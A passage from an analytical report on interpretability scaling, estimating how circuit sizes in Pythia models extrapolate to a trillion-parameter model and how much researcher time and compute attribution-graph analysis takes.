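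The edge fraction falls by a factor of 11 from the smallest model to the largest, while the number of edges rises by a factor of 5.5. Neither follows the parameter count closely. The 1B model has more parameters than the 410M model but fewer layers and heads, so its graph is an eighth of the size and its edge fraction is twice as high.

Two pairs of models allow a cleaner comparison, because the 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers and heads, and the 160M and 1B models have graphs of similar size. In both pairs, the model with more parameters has a copying circuit about a third smaller. This doesn't necessarily mean that larger models do the task with fewer connections.

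The thresholds undermine that conclusion. Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and chose one for each model by weighing circuit size against faithfulness. In both pairs, the larger model got a threshold one step looser than the smaller model's, and they report that moving to a neighbouring threshold changes circuit size by a factor of about two to three. The larger models' circuits also strayed further from the full model's predictions. KL divergence, the measure ACDC uses, is 0 for identical predictions, and it was 0.50 for the 1.4B circuit and 0.29 for the 410M circuit. At equal faithfulness, the order of circuit sizes could well reverse. Choosing a threshold for each model makes sense for comparing word frequencies within a model, which was the study's purpose, but it confounds comparisons across models.

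On the agreement task, the average circuit grew 13-fold from the smallest model to the largest and never shrank between sizes. In the 1.4B model, the copying circuit had about six times as many edges as the agreement circuit, although the model, the algorithm and the way of choosing a threshold were the same. There may therefore be no single growth rate for "circuits".

The last column of the table is relevant to the Pythia measurements of Tigges and colleagues. In the four larger models, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits with the same number of edges recovered 79 to 99%. Makou and colleagues then looked for the smallest EAP-IG circuit that recovered at least half of the accuracy. It had 1.5 times as many edges as ACDC's circuit in the 70M model and five times as many in the 1.4B model.

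From the 160M model to the 1.4B model, the copying circuit grows 1.6-fold when measured with ACDC and fourfold when measured with EAP-IG (calculated from the table). Part of the growth that Tigges and colleagues found with EAP-IG could come from the method getting worse in larger models. This is only a possibility, because the multipliers come from one task and a coarse set of circuit sizes.

Makou and colleagues suggest that EAP-IG struggles because it picks the highest-scoring edges one by one, so it can keep an edge into a component without keeping any edge out of it. But on three tasks in GPT-2 small, Wu and Barez found that connected circuits built from the same kind of scores did about as well as circuits built by the simple selection, so the cause is unsettled.

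### Many circuits for one behaviour

Repeating a search doesn't produce the same circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, two copying circuits extracted from the same frequency band shared on average 39% of their combined edges, and circuits from different bands shared 37%. Only about a quarter of the edges appeared in all three searches on a band. Yet a circuit's performance on the test prompts from another search was within 2% of its performance on those from its own search.

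Circuits for rarer words were also somewhat larger. In Pythia-1.4B they kept 3.2% of edges for the rarest of the four bands and 2.5% for the most common. Makou and colleagues argue that, despite these differences, the model copies rare and common words by the same mechanism. The edges found for only one band could not do the task by themselves, and when the researchers added them to the edges shared by all bands, they helped the other bands 81 to 97% as much as their own.

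To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, and confirmed separately that the rules used different components. In these models, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

They favour redundancy as the explanation. If a model has several routes that can do the same job, ACDC has to keep some and delete others, and small differences in the prompts affect which ones it keeps. In all the models above 70M, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance. The edges common to all five conditions recovered 71% in the 70M model and only 14% in the 1.4B model.

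A researcher who explains every edge in one extracted circuit will spend time on edges that an equally good circuit would lack. Extracting several circuits and keeping only the edges that most of them share avoids some of this work, but the saving may be small. On the agreement task, the sets of shared edges had 28 to 367 edges, almost as many as the individual circuits.

The scoring method can make a circuit look more accurate than its selected edges alone are. The strict test corrupts every edge outside the circuit, while a common, looser test keeps every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one selected edge. For the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy on the looser test was higher than on the strict test by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and 85 points in the 1.4B model.

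A study that scores whole nodes but counts only the selected edges makes circuits look smaller than they are, and the error is larger in larger models. This would make circuit growth look slower than it is, whereas EAP-IG's weakness would make it look faster.

The measured size also depends on what replaces the deleted signals. When Makou and colleagues set them to zero instead of using values from a corrupted prompt, circuits in the models with at least 410 million parameters had almost no accuracy. With average values, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68%, depending on the model. To reach 80% of the model's performance under either of these tests, the same search would have had to keep many more edges.

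### Active features per token

The measured size of a graph built from features also depends on the choice of dictionary. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer research model had 10 million features. An average of 88 were active on each token, compared with 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before pruning, a ten-token prompt would give about 880 feature nodes in the research model and 2,350 in Haiku, which looks like evidence that graphs grow with the model.

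The researchers largely set the number of active features themselves. A stronger penalty in training reduces this number but makes the dictionary less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for counts in the low hundreds because early trials suggested that these gave readable graphs. They used the same penalty at every dictionary size for the research model, but for Haiku they raised it as the dictionary grew, because the number of active features would otherwise have increased.

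The research model's dictionary also had a lower reconstruction error than Haiku's, 11.5% compared with 21.7%. With a lower sparsity penalty, Haiku's dictionary would probably have rebuilt the outputs better and used more than 235 features per token. The ratio of 235 to 88 may therefore understate the difference at equal accuracy, but two models are too few to establish a scaling law.

An inaccurate dictionary can make a graph smaller. Error nodes stand for whatever the dictionary misses, and they have no inputs, so the graph leaves out the computation that led up to them.

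The type of dictionary changes the count too. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", dictionaries trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. That saves the reader time, though Ameisen and colleagues warn that it can hide steps the original model takes.

### What a size series must hold fixed

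An exponent fitted to circuit sizes describes the models only if the measuring procedure stays equally good as the models grow. Using the same software settings does not ensure this, as the fixed pruning threshold shows. Faithfulness has to be held constant across models, measured with only the selected edges kept and with the same kind of corrupted prompt. For attribution graphs, completeness and the dictionary's reconstruction error have to be held constant instead. The mix of words in the prompts also has to match across models.

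Search quality is the hardest to keep constant, because nobody knows the size of the smallest faithful circuit in a large model. Researchers can run a slow, thorough search alongside the fast one in the smaller models, as Makou and colleagues did for copying, and see whether the gap in circuit size widens as the models grow. If it does, the fast method's trend is too steep. They can also repeat each search several times to learn how much the size varies by chance.

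Reporting circuit size at several levels of faithfulness for each model would let researchers fit the exponent b separately at, say, 60%, 80% and 90%. If the fitted values differed, a single value of b would be misleading, and a safety auditor who needs a stricter level could not use the exponent fitted at a looser one.

No published series meets all these conditions. Tigges and colleagues held faithfulness at 80% but relied on a search that may deteriorate with size. Makou and colleagues used a stronger search and repeated it, but let faithfulness vary between models. The largest model Makou and colleagues measured has 1.4 billion parameters, half the size of the largest that Tigges and colleagues measured.

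## Projecting circuit size to a frontier model

The models in which researchers have measured circuits are far smaller than the leading commercial models, and most developers of the leading models don't disclose how many parameters they have. The projections below therefore assume one trillion parameters, which is a guess chosen as a convenient round number. Nobody appears to have published such projections, so these are calculated from published measurements, which constrain them very loosely.

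### Counting a model's edges

Converting an edge fraction into a number of edges requires the model's total edge count, which can be calculated from its layout. In a model with L layers, each with H heads and one MLP block, every layer adds H + 1 components that later layers can read. A component in layer l can therefore read the input and the (l − 1)(H + 1) components in earlier layers.

Each of a head's three inputs (query, key and value) has its own edges. The heads in layer l therefore have 3H[1 + (l − 1)(H + 1)] edges between them. Adding this up over all the layers gives

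heads: 3H[L + (H + 1)L(L − 1)/2]

An MLP block has a single input, but it can also read the H heads in its own layer, which run before it. That gives it l(H + 1) edges in layer l, and over all the layers

MLP blocks: (H + 1)L(L + 1)/2

The output reads the input and every component, which adds L(H + 1) + 1 edges. The total is

E = 3H[L + (H + 1)L(L − 1)/2] + (H + 1)L(L + 1)/2 + L(H + 1) + 1

For GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, the three parts are 31,320, 1,014 and 157. They add up to 32,491, the same total Wu and Barez report. The formula also exactly reproduces their totals for three other models.

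| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 12 | 12 | 32,491 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | 16 | 32 | 386,713 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 25 | 2,235,025 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 32 | 32 | 1,592,881 |

For CodeLlama-13B, which has 40 layers of 40 heads, the formula gives 4,841 more edges than Bhaskar and colleagues published. That is exactly the number of edges that leave the input, so they seem to have left those out.

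Llama-3-8B has five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, but the graph in which researchers look for circuits has 29% fewer edges. In large models, the number of edges is close to 1.5 times the square of the number of heads, and Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads while GPT-2 XL has 1,200. Llama-3-8B's extra parameters make each component bigger without adding components. The parameter count therefore doesn't determine the size of the graph.

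### A power law through the Pythia circuits

The copying circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted with ACDC are the best available material for a fit, because they come from five models of one family. Their graphs need a different formula. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP block of a layer run in parallel, so the block can't read the heads beside it, and the researchers gave each head one joint input instead of three. All H + 1 components in a layer then have the same number of incoming edges:

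E = (H + 1)[L + (H + 1)L(L − 1)/2] + L(H + 1) + 1

This reproduces all five of their totals. Multiplying their edge fractions by a three-input total would instead give about 1,100 edges for the 70M circuit and 10,200 for the 410M one, nearly three times the real counts. They report average counts of 409 edges (70M), 1,407 (160M), 3,581 (410M), 915 (1B) and 2,277 (1.4B). These are slightly more exact than counts calculated from the rounded fractions.

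Two points are enough to fix the curve s = a × P^b. From the 70M model to the 1.4B model, the number of parameters rises 20-fold and the circuit grows 5.57-fold, so

b = ln 5.57 / ln 20 = 0.57

One trillion parameters is 714 times 1.4 billion. Raising 714 to the power 0.57 gives about 43, and 43 times 2,277 edges is about 98,000 edges. Choosing other points gives very different answers.

| Models used in the fit | b | Projected copying circuit at 1 trillion parameters |
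|---|---|---|
| 70M and 410M | 1.23 | 51 million edges |
| 70M and 1.4B | 0.57 | 98,000 edges |
| 160M and 1.4B | 0.22 | 9,800 edges |
| 410M and 1.4B | −0.37 | 200 edges |
| All five | 0.38 | 27,000 edges |

The largest projection is about 250,000 times the smallest. The last row comes from a straight line fitted to all five models on logarithmic scales, and it is less precise than it looks. The standard 95% confidence interval for b runs from −0.6 to 1.4, which at one trillion parameters gives a range from fewer than 10 edges to about 90 million.

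The largest estimate, a copying circuit of 51 million edges, can be ruled out on other grounds. If a trillion-parameter model had 100 layers of 100 heads, an invented but plausible layout, its whole graph would have only 50.5 million edges, counted the way Makou and colleagues count them.

### Correcting for thresholds and weak models

Some of the spread comes from flaws in the data that can be partly corrected. For example, the 70M model averaged only 49% accuracy on the task, against 96% or more for the others, so its circuit supports a half-learned behaviour. Dropping it and starting from the 160M model lowers the projection from 98,000 edges to 9,800.

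The pruning threshold is a bigger problem, because Makou and colleagues chose different thresholds for different models. But as a robustness check, they also report circuit sizes at the next threshold up and the next one down. One threshold, about 0.00063, appears in the results for all five models, so their circuit sizes can be compared at that threshold.

| Model | Heads in the model | Edges in the model | Circuit at the common threshold | Circuit at the chosen threshold | KL divergence at the chosen threshold |
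|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48 | 1,324 | 590 | 436 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 11,467 | 1,396 | 1,396 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 80,581 | 2,073 | 3,444 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 10,009 | 1,425 | 939 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 80,581 | 2,097 | 2,097 | 0.50 |

(These are single circuits for words drawn at their natural frequency, so they differ a little from the averages used in the fits.)

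At the common threshold, the curve no longer falls. The circuits of the 410M and 1.4B models, which share a layout, differ in size by 1%. Those of the 160M and 1B models, whose graphs are similar in size, differ by 2%, although the 1B model has six times as many parameters. In these data, circuit size increases with the number of components in the model and hardly changes with the size of each component. A line fitted to all five models explains 94% of the variation in log circuit size when the predictor is the number of edges in the whole graph, and 62% when it is the number of parameters.

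Circuits pruned at the same threshold are not always equally faithful, though. The 160M and 1.4B models were pruned at the same threshold, but the KL divergence between the circuit and the full model was 0.28 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. This is what one would expect if small errors add up, since ACDC deleted about 78,000 edges from the larger model and 10,000 from the smaller. A 1.4B circuit as faithful as the 160M one would need more edges than the table shows, so the common-threshold series probably understates growth in circuit size.

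Two pairs of models in the table happen to match closely on KL divergence at their chosen thresholds. The circuit grows 2.5-fold from the 160M model to the 410M model, and 2.2-fold from the 1B model to the 1.4B model. An exponent based on parameter count would be 0.96 for the first pair and 2.4 for the second, which can't both be right. An exponent based on graph size would be 0.46 and 0.39, which are at least close to each other.

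If circuit size grows as graph size raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.46, the invented model with 100 layers of 100 heads would have a copying circuit of 25,000 to 68,000 edges, or about 0.1% of its graph. For a model with the layout of Llama-70B (80 layers of 64 heads), the range would be 15,000 to 37,000 edges. These ranges are far narrower than the one estimated from parameter counts, but they are based on two pairs of circuits for one task, and they are narrow partly because they assume the task stays the same.

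The projection for the agreement task is also sensitive to the choice of threshold. A fit to all five models gives an exponent of 0.68 on parameters, which projects to 26,000 edges. But the 70M model's threshold was two steps looser than the one used for the three middle models, and the 1.4B model's was one step stricter. Both differences make the trend steeper. The three middle models have circuits of 99, 133 and 151 edges. A fit to them alone gives an exponent of 0.23, which projects to about 770 edges.

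The formula for researcher hours uses the number of nodes, which grows more slowly than the number of edges. Makou and colleagues report that the copying circuits include 85% of the heads in the 70M model, or about 41, and 44% of the heads in the 1.4B model, or about 170. These counts give a scaling exponent of 0.48, which projects to about 3,900 heads at one trillion parameters, although a circuit can't have more heads than the model.

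### What the projection takes for granted

The most obvious weakness of the projection is how far it extrapolates. The five models span a 20-fold range of parameters, and the projection goes another 700-fold beyond the largest, which on a log scale is more than twice the range of the data. Over that distance, an error of 0.1 in the exponent b changes the result by a factor of 1.9, and the data leave b uncertain by much more than 0.1.

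*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, a preprint by Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), would shorten the extrapolation if its results held up, but its circuit sizes are too doubtful to use as a large-model point in the fit. They claim to have extracted circuits from models as large as Llama-70B, and give sizes of 49 to 347 nodes for modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around at a fixed number). Their nodes are dictionary features, which can't go on the same curve as heads and MLP blocks, and their method leaves out attention heads. Their dictionary for Llama-70B has 65,536 features, while Anthropic's for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million, so it probably merges or misses many concepts. The preprint also gives inconsistent figures for the similarity of circuits across models, with 0.38 to 0.82 in the abstract and 52% to 82% in the introduction.

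Another assumption is that the behaviours worth explaining in a frontier model resemble the ones in the data. All but the smallest models that Tigges and colleagues studied do their tasks about equally well, so the components added as those circuits grow are probably redundant. On a task that larger models do better, some of the added components presumably compute something new, and neither their number nor the effort of explaining them has to follow the same curve. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that more complex tasks, which allow a wider range of algorithms, would show different trends.

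The task can easily affect circuit size more than scale does. In Pythia-1.4B, the copying and agreement circuits differ in size by a factor of six. With an exponent of 0.33, the value for copying at the common threshold, a model would need more than 200 times the parameters for its circuit to grow that much. Both tasks are trivial compared with an exam question or a software bug.

For harder prompts, it is also less clear which behavior a circuit explains. A circuit includes only the parts of the model's computation that differ between the real prompt and the corrupted one. Wu and Barez changed the exam question but not the answer options, so their circuits capture how the model connects the two. They point out that an earlier benchmark changed the option labels instead, for example from letters to numbers, and that circuits found this way mostly capture label matching. The same question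 in the same model can therefore yield a large or a small circuit, depending on which part of the answer the researcher wants to explain. A copying task leaves much less room for this choice.

Frontier models also differ from Pythia in design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, instead of one, and activates only a few for each token. Suppose a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model uses 5% of its parameters on any one token. Its size in the fit could be either one trillion or 50 billion parameters, and with b = 0.57 the two choices give circuit sizes that differ by a factor of 5.6. Counting by components is also ambiguous. If this model had 256 experts per layer and used two at a time, its three-input graph would have 6.5 times as many edges as one with a single MLP block per layer if every expert counted as a node, but only about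 1% more if just the two active experts counted.

Llama-3-8B uses grouped query attention, with 32 heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values. The published total of 1,592,881 edges counts separate key and value inputs for every head. Counting each shared input once would reduce the total to 805,681, about half. The number of edges in a circuit could also fall, without any change in what the model does. It is still an open question whether grouped query attention makes the circuits themselves more compact.

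Projection is hardest for behaviour that small models do not show at all, such as the multiple-choice answering studied in Chinchilla, because the series then has no data points from small models. Researchers therefore have to choose between a long series from tasks too easy to be representative and a short series, or none, from representative tasks.

Projections of circuit size don't account for long reasoning, where a model writes thousands of tokens before it answers. A circuit in these studies explains one prediction at the end of a prompt, but each token of reasoning is a new prediction that depends on the ones before it. Explaining the final answer could therefore take many circuits, and an exponent fitted to the size of single circuits can't capture that. In the formulas for effort, long reasoning raises N more than s.

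### Measurements that would narrow the range

Existing open models could provide some of the missing evidence. Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, so they form another matched pair. If the size of copying circuits scales with the size of the graph, the two models' circuits should be nearly the same size at equal faithfulness. If it scales with parameter count with an exponent of 0.57, the larger model's circuit should be about 70% bigger.

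Even a rough measurement of circuit size in Pythia-12B could distinguish the two-point fits. The line through the 70M and 410M models predicts about 226,000 edges there, the line through the 70M and 1.4B models predicts 7,800, and the falling line predicts 1,000. The measurement would also extend the series from a 20-fold to a 170-fold range of parameters, though a one-trillion-parameter model would still be 83 times larger than Pythia-12B. Pythia-12B has about a million edges even with one input per head, so running ACDC on it would take a lot of compute.

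To study harder behaviours, researchers would have to start with the smallest model that can do the task and work up through larger models in the same family. For a task that first becomes possible at 7 billion parameters, they would need to find circuits in models of perhaps 7, 70 and 400 billion parameters with the same attention design, using the same criterion for faithfulness each time. Tigges and colleagues note that few large families of models suit this work, which is one reason they studied only Pythia.

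Developers could also help by publishing the number of layers, heads and experts in their models. If the Pythia pairs are representative, those numbers would indicate circuit size better than the parameter count does.

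## Researcher time per circuit

Estimating labour from a projected circuit size requires knowing t, the time a researcher needs to describe and check one node. Nobody appears to have measured t. The available evidence is remarks, mostly from people who build or use attribution graphs, about how long it takes to interpret the graph for one prompt.

### Interpreting the Dallas graph

Lindsey and colleagues introduce their method with a prompt that requires Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Software builds and prunes the attribution graph, and people do most of the remaining work.

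The researcher first labels the features. For each one, the interface shows snippets of text that activate it, highlights how strongly it responds to each token, and lists the output tokens it makes more or less likely. Features in early layers often respond to a particular word, such as "Dallas", and those in late layers often push the model towards a particular output, such as "Austin". Both kinds are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and Ameisen and colleagues sometimes had to look at a feature's connections as well to work out what it does. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas. The law has little to do with naming the capital, so the researcher has to judge which part of the feature's meaning matters on this prompt.

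The researcher then groups features that play the same role into a supernode. In a graph for the made-up name "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features feed the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one unit. The Dallas graph has supernodes for Dallas, Texas, "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

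Researchers get the explanation by tracing the connections between supernodes. The graph shows a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and it also shows the "capital" features activating the "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features both raise the score of "Austin", partly through the "say Austin" features and partly directly. The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

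This explanation describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. They inhibited each supernode by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas supernode weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. To swap Texas for California, they first had to analyse a second graph, for a prompt about Oakland, to find the features for California.

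The second graph should take less time than the first, because some labels carry over. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that about 64% of features carried over in Google's open model Gemma-2-2B when only the entity in the prompt changed. The overlap was 80 to 92% in the early layers and at most about 50% in the late ones.

Tests can also raise new questions. On the prompt "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. To find out why, a researcher would have to keep working on an explanation that already seemed finished.

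### Reported times

Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes, and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. Validation can take longer, but they don't say by how much. Anthropic researchers have also estimated that understanding a circuit takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

These are recollections by the people who made the tool, reported without a log of hours, the number of graphs or the size of each graph. The estimate of one to two hours applies only when the method works, so it excludes the time the researchers spent on graphs they never understood. It also excludes training, although Lindsey and colleagues say that the interface takes some time to master.

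The LessWrong post cites a similar figure, about two hours per prompt for an experienced circuit tracer, from a video by Neuronpedia, a website for generating and studying attribution graphs. This may not be independent confirmation, because Neuronpedia works with Anthropic's researchers. The post's author was slower at first, spending several days printing out activations for the Dallas graph and annotating them by hand. Some of that time went into devising a new method, so it doesn't show exactly how long a beginner needs, but it does suggest that the developers' figure would be too low for a newly hired team.

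Tan, Kabir and colleagues say in *Circuit Oracle* (2026) that experts need hours of manual analysis to get a safety-relevant insight from a graph. They are presenting a system to automate this work, so they have a reason to stress how slow it is. Anthropic's researchers have a reason to stress how quick their tool is, but they also describe the work as taking hours, which makes that rough scale more believable than any single figure.

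No published study appears to have timed people as they interpret graphs of different sizes. In a joint review of circuit research, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups suggest systematically measuring the time from noticing a new behaviour to finding and validating the right explanation. They list this as an open question.

Comparisons with older methods are just as imprecise. Lindsey and colleagues say that tracing a graph takes drastically less time than starting a research project from scratch. With the older approach, a researcher guesses a mechanism and designs an experiment to test it, so the total effort is roughly the number of guesses multiplied by the effort per test. A graph takes effort to set up, but researchers can then draw their guesses from it. It is unclear how many hours this saves. Five people worked on the indirect object circuit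 in GPT-2 small and still lacked time for some checks, but we can't infer from this how long they spent.

The reported times give a rough value for t. If a graph of 55 nodes takes one to two hours, each node takes about one to two minutes, not counting validation. At the three minutes per node assumed in the worked example for the effort formulas, the same graph would take 2.75 hours, which leaves some time for validation.

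However, no source reports that the graphs interpreted in one to two hours had 55 nodes. If a graph had 300, two hours would allow 24 seconds per node, which is hardly enough to read a feature's examples. Researchers probably skip many nodes. Lindsey and colleagues call a large share of the active features on a prompt "boring". On an addition problem, for instance, many features represent only that the text is about numbers. The model needs these features, but they don't explain how it finds the answer. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out such features. One to two hours is therefore the time it takes to explain the interesting part of the computation, and explaining every node would take longer.

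### How time grows with graph size

The number of labels grows in proportion to the number of nodes, but possible interactions grow faster. A graph with n nodes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a graph with 55 nodes has 1,485. The table shows how this could affect researcher time if each label takes one minute and each pair takes one second. Both times are invented, and chosen so that the smallest graph takes between one and two hours.

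| Nodes | Pairs | Hours for labels only | Hours for labels and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1,485 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 110 | 5,995 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 220 | 24,090 | 3.7 | 10.4 |
| 440 | 96,580 | 7.3 | 34.2 |

The largest graph has eight times as many nodes as the smallest and takes about 26 times as long. In a 55-node graph, pairs of nodes account for less than a third of the time, so researchers who had worked only with small graphs wouldn't notice that time grows faster than the number of nodes.

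Pruning removes weak connections, so not every pair of nodes has an edge. But pruned graphs often keep tens of thousands of edges. In a graph with 300 nodes, 20,000 edges would connect almost half of the 44,850 pairs.

Grouping nodes into supernodes is the main way to avoid this. Sorting 220 nodes into ten groups leaves only 45 pairs of groups to consider, so labelling takes up most of the time again. How fast researcher time grows then depends on whether larger models use more steps or only more features for each step. In the Pythia circuits, larger models mostly added heads in roles that already existed, which would keep the number of groups steady. A harder behaviour with more steps would need more groups, and the number of pairs would grow roughly with the square of the number of groups. Grouping is itself labour-intensive and likely to lose information, according to Ameisen and colleagues.

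Validation could also grow with the number of pairs of features, because a graph in principle predicts the effect of changing any feature on any later one. Ameisen and colleagues usually test much less. They change a whole supernode at once, try a range of layers and use the one with the largest effect. When they checked individual pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. That is high enough to help choose what to test, but the tests are still necessary.

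Longer prompts also make graphs larger. A ten-token prompt gives 2,350 feature nodes in Claude 3.5 Haiku before pruning, so a 100-token prompt would give about 23,500, with a hundred times as many pairs of nodes. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can build the graph outwards from the most influential nodes and stop at a set number. This limits the reading time, but the researcher can't know what the missing nodes would have shown.

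Researcher time may grow less than these counts suggest. Lindsey and colleagues often found the same feature active on several neighbouring tokens with similar connections, so one label could cover all of them. They also found that at earlier prompt positions, pruning often leaves nodes only in the early layers. But in their joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list graphs for thousands of tokens as an open problem, and ask whether a few positions would dominate them.

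The public tools can produce much larger graphs than the 55-node example. The LessWrong post describes graphs for short factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B that still have 4,000 to 6,000 features after pruning at the default node threshold of 0.8. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) also reports thousands of nodes for short prompts. Users have to cut these graphs down further before they can read them. In one of the LessWrong post's comparisons, the selected part of a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan had 172 features. At one minute per label, labeling them would take almost three hours, before any tracing or testing.

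### Labels that turned out to be wrong

Ameisen and colleagues found that many of their labels were wrong for two-digit addition, a rare case where researchers can see what such mistakes look like. There are only 10,000 problems a + b with both numbers from 0 to 99, so a plot can show a feature's response to every one.

One feature responds when the two numbers being added end in 6 and 9. From the text examples, the researchers had thought that it responded to any sum ending in 5. The examples fit both labels, because numbers ending in 6 and 9 always add up to a number ending in 5. But if the feature responded to any sum ending in 5, it would be active on 47 + 38, and it isn't. It would also be active on 1,000 of the 10,000 problems, while a feature for 6 and 9 would be active on at most 200 (both calculated here).

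The wrong label also hides a step in the computation. Before its activation threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly adds up a contribution from each. If f is this total, then for any four numbers

f(x, y) + f(z, w) = f(x, w) + f(z, y)

Suppose such a feature detected every sum equal to 5. It would be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left would be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not equal 5. A feature therefore cannot detect a general sum directly from the two numbers. The model needs an intermediate step, which the features for particular pairs of digits provide. A researcher who labelled those features as sums would miss that step.

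Intervening on a single prompt might not expose the mistake. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for 6 and 9 on 36 + 59, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing a feature for sums ending in 5 should have roughly the same effect. To tell the two labels apart, a researcher would have to suspect that the label was wrong and then try a different problem, such as 47 + 38.

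Ameisen and colleagues also had trouble telling apart features that represent size at different levels of precision. They confused features that respond to only a few inputs with features that merely seem to because those inputs are common in the text examples. They don't say what share of the labels was wrong, which matters because an explanation can depend on several labels. If one label in ten were wrong and the mistakes were independent, an explanation based on five labels would have all five right 59% of the time, and one based on ten would have all ten right 35% of the time.

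That calculation may be too pessimistic, because not every wrong label spoils an explanation. The researchers found that even imperfect labels let them see significant structure, and a feature with a slightly wrong label can still be in the right supernode. But most behaviours have no complete list of inputs to check against, and Ameisen and colleagues worry that their mistakes would be much worse for the dozens of gradations of refusal features. For behaviours like refusal, the time needed to reach a plausible explanation may be a poor guide to the time needed to reach a correct one.

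A researcher can label features correctly and still misunderstand the algorithm. The joint review cites evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs for addition show tables of digit pairs. The review suggests that transcoders can break up geometric structure that the original model uses. Similarly, to find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as dedicated features for "-ent". The review leaves open whether the model combines these rough cues or the dictionary has split up a single rhyme feature.

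### Why most prompts gave no satisfying explanation

Lindsey and colleagues report getting "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, by their own judgment. They don't say how many prompts they tried or how they chose them. They published only successes, which they describe as a biased sample.

At a success rate of one in four and one to two hours per graph, each explained prompt takes four to eight hours if failures take as long as successes, or about 1.3 to 2.6 hours if they take a tenth as long. Neither range includes validation.

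Many of the failures come from what the graphs omit. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which a graph was essentially useless because it did not explain attention. One example is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph shows features that respond to the text after "(B)" leading to the answer "B", but not how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The researchers investigated further and found three features that mark correct answers, but much of their account remains conjecture. Such cases take more researcher time than the graph alone, although a later extension of the method can explain some attention patterns.

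Error nodes cause a different kind of failure, which more hours with the same graph would not fix. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. They could not trace where the refusal came from, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. An error node has no features to read and no inputs to follow, so tracing the refusal would require a better dictionary.

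Graphs also show only active features, though a behaviour can depend on a feature that stayed off. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are on by default unless a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher needs to know why those features were off, but they don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Such a comparison requires at least two graphs, and the researcher has to guess which one will help.

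Even a complete graph covers only one prompt. The joint review calls these graphs execution traces, because a graph for 57 + 39 does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To study addition more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues examined 2,931 features in their 18-layer research model. Labeling those features at one minute each would take about 49 hours, even though addition is one of a language model's simplest tasks.

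## Computing cost of finding circuits

In the formula R + N × c, R is the computation needed to train the replacement model, which happens once per model, and c is the computation needed to find one circuit, which is repeated for every prompt or behaviour. Both are measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. An H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour at the 50% efficiency that Ameisen and colleagues assume.

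### Training the replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues estimated what it would cost to train a cross-layer transcoder for two of Google's open models.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 | 1.6 |
| Width (numbers in the residual stream per token) | 2,304 | 3,584 | 1.6 |
| Features in the dictionary | 2 million | 5 million | 2.5 |
| Tokens used to train the dictionary | 1 billion | 3 billion | 3 |
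| Estimated FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 18 |
| Estimated H100 hours | 210 | 3,844 | 18 |

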